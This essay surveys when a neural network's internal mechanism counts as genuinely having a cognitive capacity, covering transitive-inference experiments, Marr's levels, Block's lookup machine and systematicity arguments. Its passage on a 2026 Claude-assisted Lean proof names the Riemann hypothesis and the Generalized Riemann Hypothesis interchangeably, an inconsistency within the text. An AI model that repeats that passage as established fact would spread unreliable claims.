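# What Internal Mechanism Would Count as Genuinely Having a Cognitive Capacity

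## The question and the terms it needs

A cognitive capacity is an ability that people name in psychological terms, such as adding, reasoning or keeping track of what somebody else believes. Psychologists detect such capacities with tests, most of them designed for humans and other animals. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The models often pass. Anyone who has a model's files can also read every number inside it, change a few and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. That makes it possible to ask what the inside of a model would have to be like for it to have the capacity, rather than just give the answers expected of something that has it.

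### A network that passes a reasoning test

If Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carla, then Anna is older than Carla. Psychologists call this transitive inference. They long treated it as a hallmark of rational thought, but pigeons, rats and monkeys also pass tests of it.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gave such a test to a very small neural network. In one run, fifteen items had a hidden order. Singh trained the network only on neighbouring pairs and then tested it on the 182 questions about items further apart. At its best point in training, the network's accuracy on these questions was at ceiling. The network represented each item as a list of numbers, in effect a point in space, and the points had lined up along a single axis in order of rank. Answering a question therefore takes one comparison, to find which of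 two points lies further along the axis.

This works because the gaps between neighbours add up. Let s(i) be the position of item i on the axis. In Singh's idealised account, training on neighbours forces every gap s(i+1) − s(i) to be at least some margin γ. Adding the gaps between item i and a later item j gives s(j) − s(i) ≥ (j − i)γ. Every distant pair is therefore ordered correctly, and the most distant pairs by the widest margin. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) makes the same point about a differently trained network, that once each item has a number for its rank, comparing those numbers always gives transitive answers.

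Can this network reason? It passed the test, but it seems never to take a step from one premise to the next. People solve such problems both with and without stepping through the premises, so working without steps would not by itself make the network unlike people. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), forty people learned one order of seven pictures from feedback on neighbouring pairs. On that order, they were more accurate the further apart two pictures stood, as expected if they compared positions on a number line. With new pictures, and the neighbouring pairs in view, they grew slower and less accurate with distance, as expected if each extra step takes time and can introduce an error. Fifteen of eighteen language models showed the same reversal in accuracy.

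Singh's evidence is correlational because Singh did not alter the line to see whether the answers changed. Russin and colleagues ran that test in their own networks. When they erased the direction that stores familiar ranks, accuracy on the familiar order dropped, but step-by-step answers were largely unaffected. When they disabled two components in each network that look up the premises, step-by-step answers got worse, but accuracy on the familiar order did not change. So a single network can have two separable ways of passing the same kind of test, and "it does it the way humans do" does not identify either one.

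### Capacity and performance

Saying that a network can reason goes beyond reporting that it got 182 questions right, because the claim also covers questions nobody has asked it yet. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) treats such a claim as one about a disposition over a range of conditions, and holds that it should specify whose disposition it is, at what time, for which family of tasks, from what inputs and with what resources. Singh's network shows why these details matter. It was trained on a fixed order and can compare any two of its fifteen items, but the test did not examine whether it could take in a new order from a list of premises, which is what most people mean by reasoning.

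More questions of the same kind would not help, as Wu shows with two imaginary machines. Both hold the same correct map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, so they agree on every question about that map, however hard. The difference appears when both receive reports of a different set of passages between the places. One machine builds a new map from the reports, and the other keeps using the old one.

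Linguists distinguish competence from performance. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts, Noam Chomsky in 1965 separated a speaker's competence, an idealised knowledge of the grammar, from performance, the imperfect use of that knowledge in actual talk. Later writers extended the distinction to other capacities. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". To avoid presupposing knowledge in the human sense, Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Firestone's definition concerns a system's internal workings, whereas Millière and Rathkopf's could, on its face, be true of a system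 whatever its internal workings were.

A familiar worry is that a system can perform well on a test without the competence the test is meant to measure, as a student who cheats does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give evidence in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that BERT, an early language model, did this. They trained it on logic puzzles made of facts and if-then rules, where the task was to say whether a given statement followed. On new puzzles generated the same way, one version of BERT scored at least 99 percent at every depth of reasoning. They then generated puzzles of the same kind by a different random procedure, and its accuracy on those that took two steps fell to 53 percent, close to chance. The rules of logic were the same in both sets, so BERT must have been relying on something else. One candidate was the number of rules in a puzzle, since a statement is more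 likely to follow when there are more rules.

The same researchers also set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. It had the same architecture as the trained one and scored about the same on the original test, but it worked very differently inside. A cleverer test was enough to expose the shortcut here, but it won't always be. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a network can earn nearly full marks for reaching the end of a chain while stepping backwards far more often than forwards. If we score only the final answer, we can't distinguish this network from one that goes straight to the end.

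A system can also fail at a task despite having the competence for it, as when a student who knows the material panics in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models rarely apply this half of the distinction, and they collect examples. Hu and Frank tested a model's grammar in two ways. They asked it outright whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, and they checked which of the two it assigned the higher probability. The second method often gave the better result. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that these probabilities are the natural place to look for a model's competence, if it has any. In another case, a small network learning clock arithmetic had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier were still lowering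 its test score. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses other failures that arise from the way a model splits up its input before any processing begins.

With enough ingenuity, one can excuse any failure, and a competence that no failure could count against is not worth attributing. *Deflating Deflationism* allows an excuse only where it explains the failure better than the absence of the capacity would. Millière and Rathkopf offer something closer to a procedure. They propose tracing the failure to its source in the system, which requires knowing what each part does. If the cause lies outside the parts that produce success, the failure is weak evidence against the competence.

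### Marr's three levels

The question "How does it do that?" has more than one kind of answer. The usual way of sorting them comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) explains it with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The first level, the computational one, concerns what the machine does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition.

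The second level, the algorithmic one, covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII or, in binary, as 100101. With Arabic numerals, the machine can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes nine. Roman numerals have no columns to carry between, so a till that used them would need different steps to reach the same totals.

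The third level, implementation, is the physical system that carries out the procedure. A child adding on paper and a cash register adding with transistors may follow the same procedure, including carrying digits.

Marr calls the levels only loosely coupled. You can know that a system adds without knowing which algorithm it uses or what it is made of, and knowing the algorithm still leaves open what the system is made of. In Marr's terms, comparing positions on a line and stepping through premises are two algorithms for one function. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways at their limits, which gives a practical clue to which one a system is using. This is why the effect of distance was so useful in the experiments on transitive inference.

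Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they start from the training objective, which is to predict the next piece of text, and show that this alone predicts some odd behaviour. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, observes that these models' objective and hardware are well understood, but the algorithmic level between them is not. The two papers divide the levels slightly differently. Ku and colleagues place circuits of artificial neurons at the implementation level, whereas Kelly places the general architecture and the chips there and uses circuits as evidence about the algorithm.

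The word "competence" can also refer to different levels. Marr thought his split between what a system computes and how it does so was roughly Chomsky's split between competence and performance, which puts competence at the computational level. Firestone's "internal rules and states" sound more like an algorithm. Two people can therefore agree about everything a model does and everything inside it, and still disagree about whether it is competent.

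### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the networks in this debate are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

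A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the others and copies over a weighted blend of their information. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (for "multilayer perceptron"), work on each position separately, transforming its vector and adding the result back in. After the last layer, a model that generates text converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. This lets the model write out intermediate steps and use them in later runs, which matters because each run has a fixed number of layers.

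Heads can do surprisingly well-defined jobs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examines a network trained to find paths through branching trees. Some of its heads find the connection in the input that leads to the current point and copy the point where that connection starts. With such heads in successive layers, the network works backwards from the goal, one step per layer. The number of heads varies widely between networks. Singh's network had one layer with two heads, the ones that Russin and colleagues built had four layers with eight heads each, and Qwen3-32B, the language model they analyzed, has 4,096 heads in all.

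Experiments on these parts often use three tools. Probing means training a simple predictor to recover information, such as an item's rank, from the network's internal vectors. Ablation means removing a component or a direction, or overwriting it with something uninformative, to see which abilities get worse. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal state with the value it had on a different input, to see whether the output changes as hypothesized.

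These methods don't provide equally strong evidence. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but, as Wu notes, the network might not use it. Ablation shows that a part matters, but often doesn't show what it contributes. Interchange interventions can test a claim about what a particular state stands for, and they are the basis of causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network matches a simpler algorithm.

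### Five views and where they part

Even if researchers used all these tools and learned exactly how a network gets its answers, philosophers and scientists would still disagree about whether it has the capacity. Most of their positions fall under one of five views.

- The right performance is enough. A system that would answer correctly over a wide enough range has the capacity, whatever is going on inside.
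- The mechanism must work on structure. The processing has to depend on the form of a problem, so that the same steps run whether the items are people, pictures or nonsense words.
- Any mechanism that fills the role counts. This is the view of those who accept multiple realizability, the thesis that different underlying mechanisms can produce one psychological kind.
- The mechanism must resemble the human one, usually in its algorithm and on some versions in its physical make-up as well.
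- The mechanism must be integrated with the rest of the system, so that its results are available for drawing further inferences, reporting and planning. A network that can only ever output "before" or "after" would have trouble here.

Much of the disagreement is about which of Marr's levels matters. Machine consciousness is a separate question, but the debate over it involves a similar disagreement. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical. In its illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on the choice of level as on how one reads the evidence.

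For cognitive capacities, people also disagree about how closely a network must match an algorithm to count as carrying it out. They disagree about whether networks form variables and roles that stay the same while their contents change, or only something that looks similar on the cases tried so far. They also disagree about whether a network that uses several mechanisms at once, some general and some not, counts as having the capacity. Where humans supplied both the name of a capacity and its only undisputed examples, it is unclear whether an algorithm that no human uses could be a case of that capacity.

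## The view that the right performance is enough

On the performance view, right answers over a wide enough range settle the matter, and nothing about a system's inside could show otherwise.

We say that a child can add in order to explain why she gets sum after sum right, including sums she has never seen, and to predict that she will get the next one right too. If we have the same reasons to make the same predictions about a machine, it seems arbitrary not to say that it can add too. We also judge that other people can add without examining their brains, and people did so for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was.

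### Turing and Dennett

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing wanted this to replace the question of whether machines can think. He saw that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed, but held that this needn't trouble us if a machine passes. So passing was meant to be enough for thinking, but not necessary for it. (Scholars still disagree about whether Turing meant to define intelligence at all.)

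The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar claim about beliefs. He held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, and that this is what having beliefs amounts to. For example, you can't work out a chess program's next move by reading its code, but you can often guess it by assuming that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are.

Even someone who judges only by performance can doubt that a chatbot has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether what chatbots write is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive, but the data inconclusive.

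### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument against the view comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first repairs Turing's test so that his argument addresses the strongest version of it.

If intelligence is just passing the test, the test can never be wrong, even when a machine passes by luck. Block therefore defines intelligence as a disposition to pass. But the judge may still reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a stupid one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out keywords such as "father". His secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room. Block removes the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that we can define a "sensible" reply without one. He also replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because someone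 who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid could answer sensibly but isn't disposed to. His final definition of intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

The usual objections to behaviourism don't work against this view of intelligence. A good actor can show pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

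Block's counterexample is an imaginary machine that stores every conversation that is short enough to type in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. There are only finitely many of these, and a huge team of programmers has written them all out, perhaps by asking each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When you type sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When you type C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour.

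This machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it is intelligent by the repaired definition. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Block argues that his counterexample works even if nobody could build the machine. He estimates that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation uses a hundred, the machine's list would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. But the definition was meant as an account of what intelligence is, so one possible case of the capacity without the intelligence refutes it, whether or not physics allows the case.

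Dennett suggested amending this view so that sensible replies count only if the system avoids an explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block points out that this is already a condition on the system's internal workings. It may also be the wrong condition, since human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes.

No human could keep up a conversation for five hundred years, which weakens another complaint about the table, that it runs out after an hour. Someone could reply that people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But that reply treats memory, motivation and the language system as separate things inside a person, and the definition was meant to avoid claims about internal mechanisms.

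Block's argument seems to defeat performance as a definition of the capacity. It is much weaker against the claim that, in the actual world, a wide enough range of right answers is excellent evidence of the capacity. The table's absurd size supports this claim. No such table exists, so anything that answers correctly over such a range must be doing something other than looking up answers.

Block's argument also sets few requirements for what intelligence needs besides the right performance. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology works very differently from ours. Denying that they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism", he says. Psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing but does not require any particular kind. Block says that the machine lacks "richness", which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning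 and problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more. Singh's small network, which ordered pairs of items it had never seen together, is not a lookup table, so Block's argument gives no reason to think either that it reasons or that it doesn't.

### A proof that no table could hold

For a long time, people who suspected language models of repeating their training data could point to how much of it there was. That suspicion does not apply to some recent results. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean,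 a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Claude could not have looked up a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, because nobody had one. The proof uses published theorems, which a model could have learned from text, but no text showed how to get from those theorems to the hypothesis. The proof was also checked by software, so its correctness doesn't rest on the opinion of judges who might be fooled. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker, and the parts that the theorems depend on through a second checker that other programmers had written independently. Neither found an error.

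The same point holds on a much smaller scale. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They note that the game has far too many positions to memorise.

The proof doesn't show how Claude found it. The checkers would have accepted the same 17 million lines from a blind search through strings of symbols, although no such search would ever finish. The certificate is equally compatible with a wide range of methods between blind search and a mathematician's grasp of the problem, such as trying many variations on known techniques and keeping whatever works. Alpöge was also working with Claude, so the achievement doesn't belong to the model alone. And solving one problem, however hard, is a single performance, whereas a capacity covers an open range. Someone who holds the performance view can take the proof as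 strong evidence, but would still want to see what else the model can prove.

### Two ways to draw a skull

The lookup table is imaginary, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare real networks that give the same outputs and differ inside. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Running the network on every position gives a picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) emphasises that this picture shows the network's behaviour over all its inputs. One can draw a similar picture for every neuron.

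One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of fifteen, and the site then produced mutated offspring. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, until it drew the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error.

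The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their internal patterns differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons handle the overall shape and features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained copy has a patchwork of internal patterns, and the two halves of the face match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity several times in disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with each other.

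Gradually varying certain single weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and the result was still a skull, whereas varying any weight in the copy produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues also varied randomly chosen combinations of weights, in case the copy's order lay in combinations of neurons rather than single ones, and got the same contrast. They found the same pattern with a butterfly and an apple. Three pictures are not many, and these networks are tiny compared with a language model, but they are enough to show that a network can produce perfect output even when its internal structure is disordered.

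Kumar and colleagues call the copy an "imposter". A defender of the performance view could reply that both networks have the capacity to draw this skull, and that the bred one has a further capacity to draw other skulls or to learn new things easily. Training both networks on something new would reveal that further capacity in their behaviour. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they learn new ones. It seems fair to widen the test to include learning, since learning is an ordinary part of what we expect from someone who has a capacity.

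Changing a model's weights by hand is closer to asking what a person would say after a small brain injury than to asking the person a question. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes representations that are equivalent to an observer but differ under intervention. Anyone who counts the results of such interventions as performance is already examining the model's internal mechanism.

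So the skull networks mostly widen the range of behaviour worth testing. They don't refute the view the way Block's machine does. That machine would still pass a wider test, because its programmers can also write out conversations in which somebody teaches it something new.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right all three times. With the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. They infer that the model added in different ways for different things. GPT-4 gets both right, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether it acquired one general procedure or learned enough separate ones to cover the cases people try. Six answers are thin evidence. They are also behavioural evidence, so an ordinary test was enough to expose the fault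 in GPT-3, much as a new set of puzzles exposed BERT's shortcut. But as a model handles more cases correctly, such faults become harder to find by testing its behaviour, whether or not its internal procedures have improved.

### Grzankowski's case against black-box testing

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a long series of new tasks, many modelled on psychological tests, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that this was the wrong method, no matter how impressive GPT-4's answers were.

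His main target is the argument that we credit other people with cognitive capacities without examining their brains. We already know from evolutionary biology and brain research that a child's brain works much like an adult's, so when a child passes a test, the best explanation is probably the same as it would be for us. A weaker version of this inference applies to crows. It doesn't apply to a language model, which has a different make-up and was trained on a vast amount of text from the internet. A test that is good enough for children may therefore not be good enough for GPT-4.

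*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million human choices from psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but on one standard decision task, other language models came close to its fit without that training, given only a description of the task. Many different internal organisations can produce the same choices, so a good fit does not show that the model chooses as people do. This counts against inferring a human mechanism from human-like behaviour, but a strict defender of the performance view never claimed that anyone could make that inference.

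Grzankowski's other worry is mimicry. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic about a century ago, tapped his hoof until unintended cues from the people around him prompted him to stop. Investigators discovered this by testing him with blinders on and with questioners who didn't know the answer. These were also behavioural tests, as Grzankowski admits, so the case supports the view that the right performance is enough. Block's lookup machine is harder to expose this way. Grzankowski also discusses an octopus imagined by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which taps into a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the messages and begins to answer them. The octopus is more flexible than Block's machine, but the messages' meaning plays no part in how it handles them. Grzankowski holds that a cognitive system must use its internal symbols because of what they represent,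 and he thinks one has to look inside the system to find out whether it does.

Grzankowski compares a small language model, GPT-2 Small, with the Othello network. When a sentence has John and Mary going shopping together and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a circuit that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Grzankowski considers this a dumb process, more like matching patterns than understanding what giving is. In the Othello network, researchers found what looked like a representation of the board. When they altered the state of a square in this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Grzankowski calls this "a real spark of intelligence", if the finding is right.

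The GPT-2 example supports looking inside the system, but perhaps not quite as Grzankowski intends. A system with only that rule would fail on a story that mentioned Mary twice, so a behavioural test could expose it. Knowing the circuit gives us a reason to try that story. Inspection alone doesn't show that the process is dumb. Grzankowski reaches that verdict by proposing what a competent speaker would rely on, such as the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves, and he offers no general account of what intelligence requires.

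## The view that the mechanism must work on structure

For capacities such as reasoning, philosophers and psychologists have long had the kind of general account that Grzankowski lacks. To get from "Anna is tall and Ben is short" to "Anna is tall", a system should split the claim into its two parts and keep the first, and it should do the same to any claim of that form. On this view, a system that reaches the right conclusion in some other way isn't reasoning.

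*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, is the best-known defence of this view. It argues against connectionism, the proposal that neural networks are good models of the mind.

### Three criteria

The view comes down to three criteria. They usually go together, but a system could meet any two of them without the other.

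Abstraction over content means that processing depends on the form or relations of the input, not on the particular items in it. Imagine a program with a separate subtraction routine for each kind of object. The pencil and chicken routines both track which number to subtract from which, and both give the right answer for any pair of numbers, including new pairs. But the program has no general way to subtract, so it would need another routine for geese. Abstraction over content is the only criterion that excludes this program. Kumar and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did something similar.

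Variable binding means temporarily linking a variable or role to a value, so that the system can retrieve the value through it. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) explains that in an ordinary computer the variable is an address in memory and the value is what is stored there, which lets one program run on any values. Neural networks have no such memory built in, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without binding. Suppose a network represents "dogs" as (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" as (0.6, 1.8). It could represent "dogs jump" by adding them, which gives (2.6, 1.5). But a sum is the same in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. To distinguish them, the network also has to record which animal fills the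 subject role and which fills the object role.

A system that only counts the words in a sentence never encounters this problem. It treats all words alike and correctly counts the words in new sentences, so it meets the other two criteria, but it can't tell who chased whom.

Systematic generalization means handling new combinations of familiar elements correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a mind that can draw a conclusion from a premise that joins one, three or five claims, but not from one that joins two, four or six. Such a mind could ignore what the claims are about and keep track of each one's position. It would still fail when given only two claims, even though it easily handles the same two as part of a group of three.

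### Why thoughts should have parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two simple machines. The first, which they call classical, writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", so a single rule covers every expression of this form, however long its parts are.

The second machine is a network. One node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activating the first activates the second. The network produces the same conclusion, but its node for "A and B" has no parts. Only the label has parts, and changing the label would not change how the network runs. To get from "C and D" to "C", the network needs a separate pair of nodes with its own connection.

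The difference matters because thought seems to be systematic. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But no native speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and nobody can think one of these thoughts but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals, though they admit that this is an empirical question. They would find it strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

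If the thought that John loves the girl has separate parts for John, the girl and loving, then a mind that can combine these parts has everything it needs to think that the girl loves John. If each thought is a single node, there is no reason a mind with one should have the other. Someone could build networks that always have both nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn want to know what mechanism ensures that natural minds with one thought also have the other. The only one they know of is constituent structure.

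Giving the network features such as "John as lover" and "John as loved" doesn't help if each feature is a unit of its own, because the two would then have no more in common than either has with the feature "has a handle". McCoy and colleagues add that a language model would need an enormous number of such features, one for every pairing of a word with a role.

The parts must also keep their meaning from one thought to the next. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This transitive inference works only if "slower than" is the same relation in both premises. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, it doesn't follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

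The argument has a gap, because constituent structure doesn't guarantee systematicity. The tape machine could have constituent structure and still lack systematicity if its rule applied only to expressions with an odd number of parts. Constituents make systematic thought easy to explain, but a defender of networks can fairly ask why networks have to guarantee it when constituents don't.

### The dilemma

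*Systematicity redux* states the challenge as a dilemma. A network that can't explain why thought is systematic is not an adequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a classical system is not an alternative to the classical theory. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) note that defenders of the classical theory were still using the "mere implementation" objection in 2023. They reply that an implementation can teach us something about what it implements.

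The dilemma is about which theory of the human mind is right, and its implications are quite different when the question is whether a particular machine can reason. A network that implemented a classical system would disappoint anyone who hoped to replace the classical theory, but it would have the capacity by the standards of the structure view, because it would really be performing operations on structure. The BERT whose parameters Zhang and colleagues set by hand to deduce step by step comes much closer to these standards than the one that learned a shortcut.

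Some researchers tried to escape the dilemma with networks that have structure without storing symbols side by side as a tape does. In 1990, for instance, Paul Smolensky proposed using tensor products, which bind a role to its filler by multiplying their vectors. *On being systematically connectionist (1994)* lists several such attempts but says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

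### Marcus on variables and Evans on concepts

The psychologist Gary Marcus tested more directly whether networks use variables. He trained simple networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which end in 0. When the networks then received 1111, they typically answered 1110, whereas someone who had grasped the rule "whatever x is, answer x" would have answered 1111. Each output unit learns its own connections. The unit for the last digit had never needed to produce a 1, and what the other units had learned about copying did not carry over to it.

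In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". The infants could then tell that pattern from a different one, even when all the syllables were new. Marcus concluded that people compute with variables from very early in life, and that a network that does the same will have to implement variables in some form.

The philosopher Gareth Evans arrived at a similar requirement by asking what it takes to have a concept. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which appeared after his death, he proposed the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for every object b they can think about. If you can think that John is happy and that Harry is bald, you must be able to think that John is bald and that Harry is happy.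 (Evans allowed an exception for combinations that make no sense, where the property is of the wrong kind for the object.)

Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory has to explain, while Evans treats it as part of what having concepts means. If a machine could represent "John is happy" and "Harry is bald" but not "John is bald", Fodor and Pylyshyn would find it odd, whereas Evans would conclude that the machine doesn't have these concepts. Evans also requires less of the internal mechanism. He wanted each thought to draw on separate abilities, such as the ability to think of John and the ability to think of something as bald, but he did not insist that these abilities take the form of symbols.

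### A hundred sentences

It is not obvious how anyone could tell whether a speaker has such separate abilities, because two people can follow different rules and still say all the same things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes an example from W. V. Quine in which boys at two schools in Denmark learn English from different grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. The boys end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, though each guides only the boys who learned from it.

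In 1981 Evans worked through a very small case of this problem, which Wright sets out and criticises in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). A language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and b stands for Harry, while the predicate F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". Fa therefore means that John is bald.

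A speaker could know this language through 100 separate axioms, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another speaker could know it through 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one for combining them (a sentence is true if its predicate fits whatever its name stands for). Both speakers would understand all 100 sentences in the same way, so no test using only these sentences could tell them apart.

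Evans held that the two speakers differ in what causes their answers. The first speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. The second has a single state for the name "a", which is active whenever any of the ten sentences about John comes up. Each of the second speaker's responses involves two such states, one for the name and one for the predicate.

The two speakers differ when their knowledge changes. Someone with shared states who has learned Fa and Gb will understand Ga on first hearing, while someone with the list has to learn it separately. If brain damage destroys the shared state for a, the speaker loses all ten sentences about John, but a speaker with the list can lose any one sentence and keep the other 99. If both speakers discover from a single sentence that a stands for John's brother and not for John, the one with shared states corrects all ten sentences at once,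 while the one with the list still has the other nine wrong.

The philosopher Martin Davies turned this into a general requirement. If a theory derives several sentences' meanings from the same axiom, then a speaker who has tacit knowledge of the theory must have a common cause behind the corresponding responses. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)* explains why not every common cause is enough. Davies imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns, where each row and each column depends on its own supply of nutrients. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses ten related sentences at once, exactly as if a shared axiom had been lost. But the speaker still has only a stored list, and the nutrient supply, though a common cause, carries none of the information that an axiom would.

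Revision matters as well as loss because a failed nutrient supply could make a speaker lose ten sentences together but couldn't make the speaker correct them together. Revision can also distinguish theories that differ less than the list and the 21 axioms do. For example, building the rule for combining names and predicates into each of the ten predicate axioms leaves 20 axioms. Suppose the speakers learn that joining a predicate to a name actually denies that the predicate applies. A speaker with 21 axioms would have to change only the combining rule, while a speaker with 20 would have to change all ten predicate axioms.

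*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the doubt that someone could invent a version of the nutrient story for revision too, in which some mechanism changes ten entries together but has nothing to do with what they mean. Wright makes a different objection. If the evidence shows that one physical state is involved in all ten sentences about John, it supports the 21 axioms, but it equally supports a list of 100 meanings with a note that ten of them share a cause. The pattern of learning and loss doesn't show that the shared state is about John.

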